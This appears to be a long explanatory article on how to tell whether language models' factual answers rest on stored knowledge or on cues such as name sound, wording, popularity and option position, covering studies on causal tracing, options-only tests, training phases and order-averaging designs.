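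Sartwell and Nozick both deny that a lucky guess is knowledge, Sartwell because a guess is not a belief and Nozick because it has no justification. Right answers based on cues are harder to exclude. In a well-known example, John mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden from his view. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, yet he is right only by luck. A model that infers "Sweden" from the name Lindgren is in a similar position. Such inferences are often right, but the model would give the same answer if Lindgren had been born in Denmark.

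A test must also account for answers that change with the wording. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but answer "Hamburg" when the sentence is phrased differently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording with the share it gets right in every wording. The gap is widest for models of middling accuracy but is still visible in strong ones.

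The study treats a right answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign of latent knowledge, which can overstate what a model knows. A model guessing at random on five wordings of a four-option question would get at least one right 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), but all five right only 0.1% of the time.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, looked for instability inside the network. They put 4,411 factual and mathematical questions to 16 open models, varying the wording, format, context and language. Just before each answer, they recorded the model's internal state as a vector. They then measured how far the vector moved from its position for the original question, after removing any shift that all questions shared. If *d* is the typical distance moved, divided by the usual distance between two different facts of the same type,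 the stability score is

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

A score of 0.5 means that rewording a question moved the vector as far as switching to a different fact would.

Among questions that Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly in their original form, it answered 83.8% of the new versions correctly when its internal state was stable and 66.3% when it was not. Shi and colleagues measured stability and accuracy on different versions, so stability predicted accuracy on versions that were not used to measure it. This is still only a correlation, and obscure subjects could cause both the instability and the errors. Stability also did not reliably increase with model size. From the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1% while the stability score fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

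Rewording a question is a good way to detect a lucky guess, but it does little to detect an answer inferred from a cue. For example, a model that infers nationality from names will answer "Sweden" for a Swedish-sounding name however the question is phrased.

### Four ways to complete a sentence

Saynova and colleagues developed a method called PRISM to collect examples in which a model completes a sentence in one particular way. It sorts completions into four scenarios using three criteria:

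| Scenario | Is it a fact? | Same answer across wordings? | Free of cues? | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | No | – | – | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Yes | No | – | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct: Berlin) |
| Heuristics | Yes | Yes | No | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
| Exact recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

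An answer met the second criterion if it was among the model's three likeliest completions for at least five wordings. It counted as a guess if it appeared there for only one. For the third criterion, the researchers checked for three cues:

- **Shared words.** The answer repeats part of the name, as when GPT-2 XL completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell".
- **The sound of the name.** The answer is among the ten likeliest completions of a sentence such as "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:".
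- **The wording.** The answer is among the ten likeliest completions when "He" or "She" replaces the name. GPT-2 XL made the invented Balo Windhair a citizen of Canada, apparently because "has a citizenship of" suggests that country to it.

The examples of heuristics all concern invented subjects. For questions about people, the researchers generated 1,000 fantasy names and 200 each of German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese names, then removed any that matched a real entity in Wikidata. No model can have memorised where a nonexistent person was born, so a confident answer must come from something other than recall. The researchers counted an example as exact recall only if the model answered correctly about a real subject with a Wikipedia page-view score above 1,000.

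Saynova and colleagues then applied their checks to facts from CounterFact, a set that several influential studies had used to find where models store knowledge. GPT-2 XL completes 1,209 of the CounterFact sentences correctly, and those studies had assumed that it does so by recalling the facts. The checks flagged 510 of the 1,209 as probably resting on heuristics: 335 because of the wording, 155 because of the name and 20 because of both. Only about 478 passed the checks and had a subject popular enough to make recall likely.

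Some of the sentences were unsuitable. GPT-2 XL completed "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of" with "medicine", which counted as correct despite the "not". For 22 sentences, scrambling the subject's name raised the probability of the expected answer, so the model cannot have got the answer from the name.

The figure of 510 is a rough estimate, because a flag shows only that a cue was available. A model may have learned that Lindgren was Swedish and also associate her name with Sweden. The name check can even flag knowledge as a cue, because it uses the person's full name, and what the model has learned about a famous Lindgren may influence its answer. The checks also miss some cues. They did not flag 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident answers about invented subjects, including one that put "Nina Schopenhauer" in the field of philosophy. Even the table's example of exact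 recall is open to doubt, since Ong is a common surname in Singapore.

### What happens inside the network

If recall and heuristics are different processes, they should look different inside the model. Saynova and colleagues tested this with causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the sentence normally and record the probability of the answer.
2. Add noise to the vectors that represent the subject's name, which usually makes the answer less probable.
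3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one internal state, at one word and one layer, to its value in the normal run.

The importance of that state is the share of the lost probability that it recovers:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}{P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the noise lowers the probability of "Sweden" from 60% to 10% and restoring one state raises it to 35%, that state has an importance of 0.5.

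In a second experiment, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Scenario | Most important states | Largest fall in the answer's probability when the name is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | End of the name, middle layers | About 80% |
| Heuristics | No decisive place | Little or none |
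| Guesswork | End of the sentence, late layers | About 40% |
| Generic text | End of the sentence, late layers | About 7% |

The pattern for exact recall supports the earlier theory that the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. But a set of examples split equally among recall, heuristics and guesswork produced much the same pattern. An average over correct answers can therefore make a model appear to recall facts even when it often uses heuristics or guesses.

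A small classifier given only the tracing results identified the right scenario in 72% to 78% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Researchers could therefore plausibly someday detect heuristics from a model's internals. However, all the heuristics examples have invented subjects and all the recall examples have fairly popular ones, so the classifier may partly be detecting whether the name is familiar. Separating heuristic use from familiarity would require cases in which a model relies on a cue for a subject it also knows well.

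The models are also old and small. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and has 1.5 billion parameters. The two Llama 2 models that gave similar tracing results date from 2023 and have 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. None of them generated any reasoning before completing the sentence.

### Answering without the question

A cruder check, possible with multiple-choice tests, is to hide the question and show only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four models and three sets of questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. They found no evidence that memorised test questions alone explained this. Preferences for individual options did not fully explain it either, which suggests that the models also compared the options with each other.

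Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, went further and trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3, to pick the right option without ever seeing the question:

| Test | Accuracy from the options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, second version | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |

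MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA both contain options written with the help of language models, which may have made the wrong ones easier to spot. These scores measure how much information a model can get from the options after training on similar questions, not how much an ordinary model uses. Without that training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. A model that can use a shortcut when it sees only the options may also ignore it when it can read the question.

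### Recognisable options in a legal exam

A high score without the question can also come from position bias, if the model favours a position where the right answer happens to be common. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, the study of the Ukrainian exam for judges, separates the two on a much larger scale than in its test with 400 questions. If *q* is how often a model picks each position and *g* is how often the right answer is there, a model that ignores the content would score

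$$\text{habit} = \sum_j q_j\,g_j$$

Llama 3.1 8B picked A 92% of the time, and A was right for 29.0% of the questions. That alone gives 0.92 × 0.290 = 26.7%, and the other positions bring the total to 28.7%. Its actual score was 29.2%, so it got almost nothing from what the options said. Other models got far more:

| Model | Score without the question | Habit | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
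| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |

These results come after an attempt to remove the guessable questions. The study first showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options of all 11,990 questions in eight random orders. Haiku picked the right option all eight times for 1,419 questions, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing every question that Haiku got right at least five times left 8,128, on which it scored 20.4%. GPT-5.6 still answered more than half of these correctly, so removing the questions that one model can guess may leave many that a better model can guess.

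One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently, and the right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions". A wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the law's wording. A model that knows the civil code can recognise the right phrase without seeing the question. That is legal knowledge, but the exam is supposed to test whether the model can apply it to a question.

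The models' answers did not seem to come from memorizing the published exam. The study tested this by hiding one wrong option and prompting the models for its exact text, which a model could hardly reproduce unless it had been trained on the exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the original text in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, but neither was better at guessing the answers to those questions than to the rest.

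On LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% when given only the answer options, slightly below chance. The options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question, so they can't be interpreted without it.

Another experiment in the study suggests that models rely on this shortcut much less when they can see the question. It replaced the wrong options in 197 questions with right answers to other questions, so that all four options were correct statements of law. This lowered Sonnet 4.6's score from 38.6% to 16.8% without the question, but only from 79.2% to 74.6% with it. The second drop should have been much larger if Sonnet had often chosen whichever option sounded like real law.

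### Inferring the missing question

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may have inferred the question from the options rather than used a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four options: a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only option connected with a drink, or it could infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that. In the second case, it needs the same knowledge as someone who can read the question.

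BenchMarker, a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, tries to tell these cases apart. It gives GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the answer options, and each model reasons step by step, chooses an answer and guesses the question. Another model then judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if the models choose the right answer but fail to guess the question.

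Models could answer 83% of the TruthfulQA questions from the options alone, but BenchMarker classified only 6% as having shortcuts. Across 12 tests, ten models were right on 77% of the questions with shortcuts and 77% of those without, so these shortcuts do not seem to inflate scores much.

The judge, GPT-5, is fairly reliable. It agreed with human annotators on 82% of 271 questions, while a judge that never reported a shortcut would have agreed on 64%. A bigger problem is that the models may have seen the test before. BenchMarker also found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online, and a model that remembers a question could reproduce it perfectly from memory, which the tool would count as legitimate reasoning. A model might also choose an option first and then make up a question to fit it, much as some models invent numbers to support a comparison they have already made.

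### Letting the model answer freely

Removing the options prevents all these shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a model answers in its own words and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. They measured how well different methods agree with accurate grading of the free answers, using Scott's π:

$$\pi = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

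Here *P* is a rate of agreement. Two graders who agree on 85% of answers, when they would agree on 50% by chance, have a π of 0.70.

On difficult mathematics problems, a matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. Multiple choice reached 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked the right option for problems it could not solve on its own. Removing the options from the science questions in GPQA-Diamond lowered accuracy by more than 20% across the models and changed their ranking. The best model scored 60% without the options.

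Shortcuts explain only part of that fall. A person may recognise a name but be unable to recall it, and models also can't always retrieve facts they have stored. A low score on free answers can therefore understate what a model has learned.

Answer matching works only if a question has one clear answer. Many multiple-choice questions are too vague without their options, and Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of theirs. They also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague answers. Free answers also don't remove cues in the question itself. For example, a model can still use the name to guess how to complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in".

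### Does a model know an order?

If a model's answers about which cities are larger reflect knowledge, they should fit a single ranking. Some answers might be wrong, especially for cities of similar size, but the mistakes should follow a pattern. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests for that pattern in seven open models, using the American cities mentioned earlier and the half-lives of 50 radioactive isotopes. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders.

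Suppose a model picks city A over B in 70% of comparisons and B over C in 80%. If it has one ranking and its errors are random, A must be even further ahead of C, so it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time:

$$P(A \text{ over } C) \ge \max\big(P(A \text{ over } B),\; P(B \text{ over } C)\big)$$

The rule applies whenever both probabilities on the right-hand side are at least one half. If the rule requires the model to pick A over C at least 80% of the time and it does so only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 20 points. The study averaged these shortfalls over all groups of three and compared the result with simulations of a single noisy ranking.

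The models fell short by more than the simulations predicted, but the size of this excess varied widely. For the cities, with wording and order held fixed, it averaged 6.3 points in OLMo 3 7B and 0.02 points in Qwen 3.6 35B, which is negligible in practice.

DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about Denver, the 19th largest American city, illustrate this inconsistency. The study explained the model's choices best with a mixture of rankings, as if the model picked one at random for each comparison. The most common ranking puts Denver 41st. Two others, which together account for 41% of the comparisons, put it third, close to New York. None is close to the truth, and one answer about Denver does little to predict the next.

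The study concludes that no single noisy ranking can explain the choices, but its test assumes that the noise is equally large for every city. A model could break the rule simply by being less sure about some cities than others. Suppose it knows that A has 900,000 inhabitants and B has 800,000, but has only a vague idea of C, with an estimate of 700,000 and a standard deviation of 500,000. If each comparison uses a fresh draw from a normal distribution for C, the model picks:

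- A over B 100% of the time
- B over C 58% of the time
- A over C 66% of the time

Under the rule, A should beat C every time, so this model falls 34 points short. Yet it sensibly uses a single set of estimates. Some of the apparent evidence for several rankings may therefore come from estimates that are precise for some cities and vague for others.

A model whose comparisons fit a single ranking does not necessarily know the subject either. One ranking was enough to describe how OLMo 3 7B compared half-lives, but several were needed for city populations, a more familiar subject. The study suggests that a model with no useful knowledge of a subject may use one uninformative ranking, while partial knowledge produces several competing ones. A model that ranked cities only by fame would also be perfectly consistent and would often be right.

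## How the reliance on cues arises in training

Tests on a finished model can show that it relies on a cue, but not when or why it began to. Chan and colleagues, who posed the question about France and Brazil, therefore trained small models from scratch and tested them every 200 steps. Each step adjusted the parameters once, after about 262,000 tokens of text.

### Tracking choices from step to step

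The models had 163 million parameters and the same design as GPT-2. The researchers trained each one on two passes over about a billion tokens, in 7,560 steps. Most of the text came from the pretraining data of OLMo-2. Models this small do not learn to compare countries from such text alone, so the researchers mixed in practice sentences such as "among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is Brazil". They trained every version three times with different random settings.

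The researchers asked each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, about every pair of countries in both orders. They also counted how often each country had appeared in the training text so far, under any of its names. They used these counts in the regression on mentions and area from the opening section, where *b*₀ is the preference for the first or last name and *b*₁ is the weight of mentions. To measure a feature's importance, they removed it, refitted the equation and noted how much worse the predictions became. If the full equation predicts 80% of the choices and the version without mentions predicts 68%, mentions have an importance of 12 percentage points. They named each phase after its most important feature.

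Importance is the drop in the equation's accuracy when a cue is removed, which can differ from the share of choices that follow the cue. If a model always picked the last name, the full equation would predict every choice and the version without *b*₀ about half, so position would have an importance of only 50 points. Importance can also be close to zero when a cue does affect choices. At the end of its main pretraining stage, OLMo-2 32B followed the first name in 8.2% of country pairs and the last name in 4.6%, but position had an importance of only 0.1 points because these opposite effects largely cancel in *b*₀. Mentions and area also overlap as predictors, so removing one reduces accuracy only slightly if the other can take its place.

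### Frequency, position, area

The small models first chose the country that had appeared more often in their training text. Later they chose by position, whichever countries the question named. Some of them finally learned to choose the larger country. Whether they got that far depended on the share of practice sentences in the text:

| Practice sentences | Frequency phase | Position phase | Correct comparison |
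|---|---|---|---|
| None | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Lasts to the end | Never |
| 0.01% | The same | Lasts to the end | Never |
| 0.1% | The same | Short | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | The same | None | Within the first 1,000 steps |

The researchers set these shares, so the differences between the rows are effects of the practice sentences. A rough calculation helps explain the threshold. If a practice sentence takes about 20 tokens, a share of 0.01% is about 5,000 sentences per pass through the text, too few to include most of the 23,220 pairs of countries. A share of 0.1% is about 50,000 sentences, and 1% is about 500,000.

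Abrupt changes of this kind also occur when models learn facts. Gu and Lyu report in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that the amount a model learns from a small, fact-rich part of its training data can jump as that part's share or the model's size increases.

In a further run with 1% practice sentences, Chan and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs and tested the model only on those. Area became about as important for these pairs as for the ones the model had practised, so the small models were not simply memorising the answer for each pair.

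The model answers correctly in the third phase, but this result doesn't show that it recalls two areas and compares them. Every country still appeared in other practice sentences, so the model could have worked out a ranking without knowing any areas, for example from sentences saying that Brazil is larger than Peru and Peru is larger than France. Its choices would then follow area just as closely.

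Chan and colleagues suggest that in each phase the model uses the easiest useful pattern it can learn at that point. Frequency requires only word counts, position requires some grasp of sentence structure, and area requires facts. This explanation is plausible for frequency and area, but position is harder to explain, because the preference also appeared without any practice sentences, when the model had no comparisons to learn from. It may be a side effect of a more general tendency to copy words from earlier in the text. The researchers leave that possibility to future work.

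### The effect of uneven mentions

A few countries get most of the mentions in ordinary text. China appears 441 million times in the OLMo-2 data and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. In the ordinary text used to train the small models, the rarest country appeared 26 times and the most common 165,998 times.

To test whether this unevenness causes the frequency phase, Chan and colleagues selected other passages, so that nearly every country had about 10,000 mentions. They evened out the practice sentences separately, keeping their share at 0.1%. The results for comparisons of area were:

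| Ordinary text | Practice sentences | Mentions of the most common country for each mention of the rarest | Frequency phase | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | Uneven | 6,800 | Strong | Weakest |
| Uneven | Even | 320 | Strong | In between |
| Even | Uneven | 65 | Much weaker | In between |
| Even | Even | 11 | Almost absent | Earliest and strongest |

Comparisons of countries' economic output showed the same pattern. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Chan and colleagues wrote that the frequency phase disappears when mentions are evenly distributed. In the paper's November 2026 version, they describe the phase as weaker, which fits these results better.

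People's birth years were an exception, with a frequency phase that was strong when the practice sentences were uneven and weaker when they were even. The researchers suggest that this is because people appear much less often than countries in the ordinary text, with at most 9,598 mentions and sometimes none, so the practice sentences make up more of the training text about them.

This is the best evidence that uneven mentions cause a preference for frequent names, though the selection also changed which subjects the text covered. It is less clear why even mentions helped the models learn the comparison. The preference for famous names may have interfered with that learning. But evening out the mentions also gives the models far more text about obscure countries, and most test pairs include at least one of these countries.

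The preference for frequent names faded during training but may not have vanished. Even late in training on uneven text, the small models were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country. Some of this difference could again come from larger gaps in area between the countries in those pairs.

### The same phases in OLMo-2

Chan and colleagues then applied the regression to saved checkpoints of four OLMo-2 models trained on ordinary pretraining text without added practice sentences. All four relied first on frequency and later on position. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters continued to rely on position. Area became important in the 13-billion-parameter model after about 1 trillion tokens, and in the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion tokens.

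The phases are partly visible in the models' accuracy on country areas:

| Tokens read | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 billion | 62.9% | 68.0% | 68.2% | 61.5% |
| About 100 billion | 52.3% | 45.9% | 57.3% | 61.3% |
| About 500 billion | 44.5% | 63.7% | 71.7% | 78.3% |
| About 1 trillion | 45.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| End of the main stage (4 to 5 trillion) | 60.9% | 64.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |

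Early accuracy is well above chance, probably because larger countries tend to get more mentions. It then falls in the three smaller models as they come to rely on position, since a model that followed position alone would score 50%. After nearly 4 trillion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model was still less accurate than after 17 billion tokens. This loss may come from the model's switch from popularity to position, which doesn't help it answer correctly, rather than from forgotten geography.

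Two details don't fit this account neatly. First, none of the three phases explains why the 1-billion model's score fell to about 44%. A score below 50% means that the model chose the smaller country in both orders more often than it chose the larger one in both. Second, Chan and colleagues conclude that the two smaller models never learn the task, but the 7-billion model's final score of 64.7% means that many of its choices did depend on the countries. The countries' fame could explain this, and so could partial knowledge of their areas, which is hard to separate from fame in the regression.

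The researchers also tested the 32-billion model on nine other comparisons, such as the box office of films and the founding year of universities. The model had to pick the larger value in one version of each comparison and the smaller value in another, which made 18 tasks. At the first public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the most important feature in 15 of them. A phase was missing in some tasks, but the phases that appeared mostly came in the same order.

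The 15 tasks include eight of the nine that ask for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that the early model responds to frequency itself rather than to partial knowledge of the answer. However, a feature's importance doesn't show which name the model favors. It would be just as high if the model chose the rarer name whenever the question asked for the smaller value, so the argument also depends on the sign of *b*₁.

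The favoured position varied between tasks. After 1 trillion tokens, the model followed the first name in 42.3% of film pairs compared by box office and the last name in 0.3%. For universities compared by founding year, it followed the last name in 34.1% of pairs and the first in 0.9%. At an earlier checkpoint, it followed the last name in 72.5% of pairs of people compared by birth year. The questions about universities and people both ask which is more recent, so the wording may influence which position the model follows.

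The first public checkpoints come too late to show the start of training, so Chan and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model. From step 200 onwards, frequency led at every test in seven of the nine comparisons. The true value led in the other two, film box office and state population, but the researchers attribute this to noise because the model was still poor at both at the end of training.

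The OLMo-2 results show only a correlation between the training text and the phases in large models. Nobody changed those models' training data, so the results don't show that uneven mentions cause the frequency phase. Mention order does have a causal effect at each checkpoint, which the researchers tested by reversing the order of the names, but it is still unknown why the preference develops.

### Frequency in ordinary word prediction

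Frequency also comes first when models predict ordinary words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and three different network designs. They took words from sentences on the web and tried to predict the logarithm of the probability that each model gave them. They used three numbers:

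- **Word frequency:** how common the word is in the training text.
- **Short sequences:** how often the word follows the four words before it. For "tea" after "a hot cup of", this is the count of "a hot cup of tea" divided by the count of "a hot cup of".
- **Similarity to the context:** the cosine between the word's vector and the average vector of the words before it.

The models' probabilities first came to depend mostly on word frequency. The weight of frequency then fell and that of short sequences rose, before both levelled off. Similarity was linked to the probabilities from early in training onwards, even when the regression included frequency and short sequences. At the peak of the frequency phase, the three measures together explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. That share then fell, most sharply in the largest models, but stayed above 50%.

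The 98% figure comes from an early peak, before the models do well on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues also used only sentences with no capital letters after the first word, so the test contains hardly any names of countries, rivers or people. And short sequences, like co-occurrence, can reflect facts. For example, "Ottawa" often follows "capital of Canada is" because it is the capital. The figure therefore doesn't show that models base 98% of their factual answers on cues.

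A close fit across all words also says little about the choice between two candidates. If the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of σ, the part that the regression leaves unexplained has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_{\text{unexplained}} = \sigma\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

where *R*² is the share of variance explained. Suppose σ is 3, in natural logarithms. With an *R*² of 0.5, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 2.1. For two independent candidates, the difference between their unexplained parts then has a standard deviation of 3.0, which changes the odds between them by a factor of about 20. Knowledge could easily decide the answer within that margin. Even with an *R*² of 0.98, the factor is 1.8, enough to reverse a close choice.

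Chan and colleagues did not test the link with similarity, that is, whether a name's association with words such as "larger" affects choices during training. Gottesman and colleagues have released about 4,000 checkpoints of their LMEnt models and the labelled training text, which would make this test possible. However, those models have at most 1 billion parameters and may be too small to learn the comparison itself.

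### How a network compares two quantities

The regressions show what a model's choices follow, but not how the network arrives at them. Researchers have traced some of the steps in finished models, mostly with written numbers. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5 7B completes sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model has 28 layers, and the comparison takes place near the middle:

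1. By layer 13, the network has encoded the size of each number along a direction in its internal state.
2. In layer 14, one component copies the size of the first number to the place where the model has just read the second. The two sizes now form a sum, **v**₁*f*₁(*y*₁) + **v**₂*f*₂(*y*₂), in which each number *y* has its own direction **v**, and *f* turns the number into a distance along it.
3. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to limited ranges of numbers, and some of them compare the two numbers within such a range.
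4. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into a signal for which number is larger.

The researchers checked these steps by copying parts of the internal state from one run into another. When they copied the state for 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied state carried the information that the first number wins, and the model then gave whichever number came first. If the state had carried the winning number itself, the model would have answered 60.

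The network thus stores the result of a comparison as a position in the prompt. If a general preference for the first or last name feeds into the same signal, it could help explain why mention order so often outweighs knowledge, but Hindupur and colleagues did not test this. Their interventions show that changing these components is enough to change the answer, but the model may also reach the answer in other ways. They tested only one model, mostly on two-digit numbers with different first digits.

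To compare names, the model first has to retrieve a value for each one. When El-Shangiti and colleagues shifted the stored birth year of the second person in a question, answers changed only if the shift was made in about the first half of the layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the effect stopped at around layer 16, just after the layers in which Hindupur and colleagues found the comparison of written numbers. Names and numbers may therefore share a mechanism, but the match is only suggestive because Qwen2.5 7B gave the expected "yes" or "no" to at most 58% of the questions about birth years.

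**Numbers with units.** A model can also compare two quantities by cues when both are in the prompt. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. With *r* for the number and *s* for the size of the unit, the right answer depends on the sign of

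$$\log\frac{r_1}{r_2} + \log\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

In base ten this is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and much less so when they were close. The researchers then tested which features best predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. These are the shares of variance explained for Qwen3 4B and metric lengths:

| Features in the regression | All questions | Lengths within a factor of about 1.6 |
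|---|---|---|
| True ratio of the lengths | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both lengths in a common unit | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

When two nearly equal lengths are given in different metric units, the one in the larger unit has the smaller number, so the unit and number cues conflict. The model's preference in these cases depends mostly on the cues and hardly at all on the lengths.

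Sasaki and colleagues found support for the same explanation when they changed the models' internal state. Altering the parts that track the differences in number and unit changed the answers as predicted more often than altering the parts that track the converted lengths. Altering the parts that track converted lengths still worked better than chance, so the models seem to represent those lengths to some extent. The study covers only short answers, not answers in which a model writes out the conversion first.

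A preference for a position can also override such a comparison. When Yuchi and colleagues asked which of two numbers in different notations was larger, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always named the second, although a classifier could identify the larger number from their internal activity in 98.4% and 96.4% of cases, respectively. The classifier may make part of the comparison itself, because it can subtract one size from the other if the activity contains both.

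OLMo-2 7B showed the same gap between its internal activity and its answers, and it was also one of the models that never left the position phase for country areas. It may never have developed a way to compare areas, or it may have one but prefer a position strongly enough to override it. Tracing the comparison through its checkpoints could show which explanation is right.

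## What makes answers depend less on the cues

Most of the remedies that researchers have tested deal with mention order and option letters. They leave popularity and similarity alone, for a reason that a simple model makes clear. Suppose the score of candidate *i* is a sum of what the model knows (*k*), the pull of the candidate's fame (*f*), the pull of its similarity to the question (*s*) and the pull of its place in the prompt (*p*):

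$$u_i = k_i + f_i + s_i + p_{\text{place}(i)}$$

To remove the effect of mention order, one can ask the question several times, reordering the candidates so that each appears in every position equally often, and average each candidate's scores. Position then adds the same amount to every candidate's average and no longer affects the choice. Averaging doesn't remove the effects of popularity and similarity, because they stay with a candidate in any position. A model that answers "France" because France is famous will still answer "France" after averaging, and more consistently than before.

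### Averaging over several orders

A comparison question with two names has only two orders, so asking twice and averaging the probabilities removes the effect of order completely. With four options there are 24 orders, with six there are 720, and with ten more than 3.6 million. Researchers therefore use a small selection. These are the choices for four options:

| Orders used | Runs | Each option equally often in each place? | Each pair equally often in both sequences? | Each pair equally often side by side? |
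|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order and its reverse | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Rotations | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Williams design | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All orders | 24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rotations, the usual choice, move the first option to the end, again and again. The Williams design, which dates from 1949, starts with options 1, 2, 4 and 3 and adds one to each number for the next run, with 1 following 4:

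| Run | Rotations | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toronto, Ottawa, Montreal, Vancouver | Toronto, Ottawa, Vancouver, Montreal |
| 2 | Ottawa, Montreal, Vancouver, Toronto | Ottawa, Montreal, Toronto, Vancouver |
| 3 | Montreal, Vancouver, Toronto, Ottawa | Montreal, Vancouver, Ottawa, Toronto |
| 4 | Vancouver, Toronto, Ottawa, Montreal | Vancouver, Toronto, Montreal, Ottawa |

Under rotation, Ottawa comes directly after Toronto in three of the four runs and never directly before it. Toronto and Montreal are never side by side. In the Williams design, every city comes directly before every other city exactly once, and runs 3 and 4 are runs 1 and 2 in reverse.

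*Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) describes an order effect that averaging over rotations cannot fully remove. Suppose Toronto gains from coming before Ottawa, Ottawa from coming before Montreal, and Montreal from coming before Toronto. If an order of four options meets two of these conditions, so does every rotation of it, but the average over all 24 orders is one and a half. The Williams design gets this average right because it includes the reverse of each order, and the reverse of an order that meets two conditions meets one.

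They measured what each design leaves behind as the squared distance between its averaged probabilities and the average over all orders:

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{p}_{\text{design}} - \bar{p}_{\text{all orders}} \rVert^2$$

They tested seven open models on MMLU-Pro questions cut to six options, which takes six runs per question with either design. Here are three of the seven:

| | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.1 8B |
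|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one order | 64.0% | 69.8% | 38.9% |
| Accuracy, rotations | 68.9% | 75.6% | 47.6% |
| Accuracy, Williams | 69.6% | 76.5% | 49.6% |
| Order variance left by rotations | 13.5% | 11.1% | 4.5% |
| Order variance left by Williams | 5.2% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Answers that change with the starting order, rotations | 14.2% | 13.8% | 28.1% |
| Answers that change with the starting order, Williams | 9.7% | 9.4% | 20.2% |

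For Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, which the paper calls frontier models, the Williams design cut the error by 61.2% and 40.0% compared with rotations. The absolute reductions are small, 0.0050 and 0.0083 on a scale from 0 to 2. In all seven models, the share of answers that changed with the starting order was 4.3 to 7.8 percentage points lower with the Williams design.

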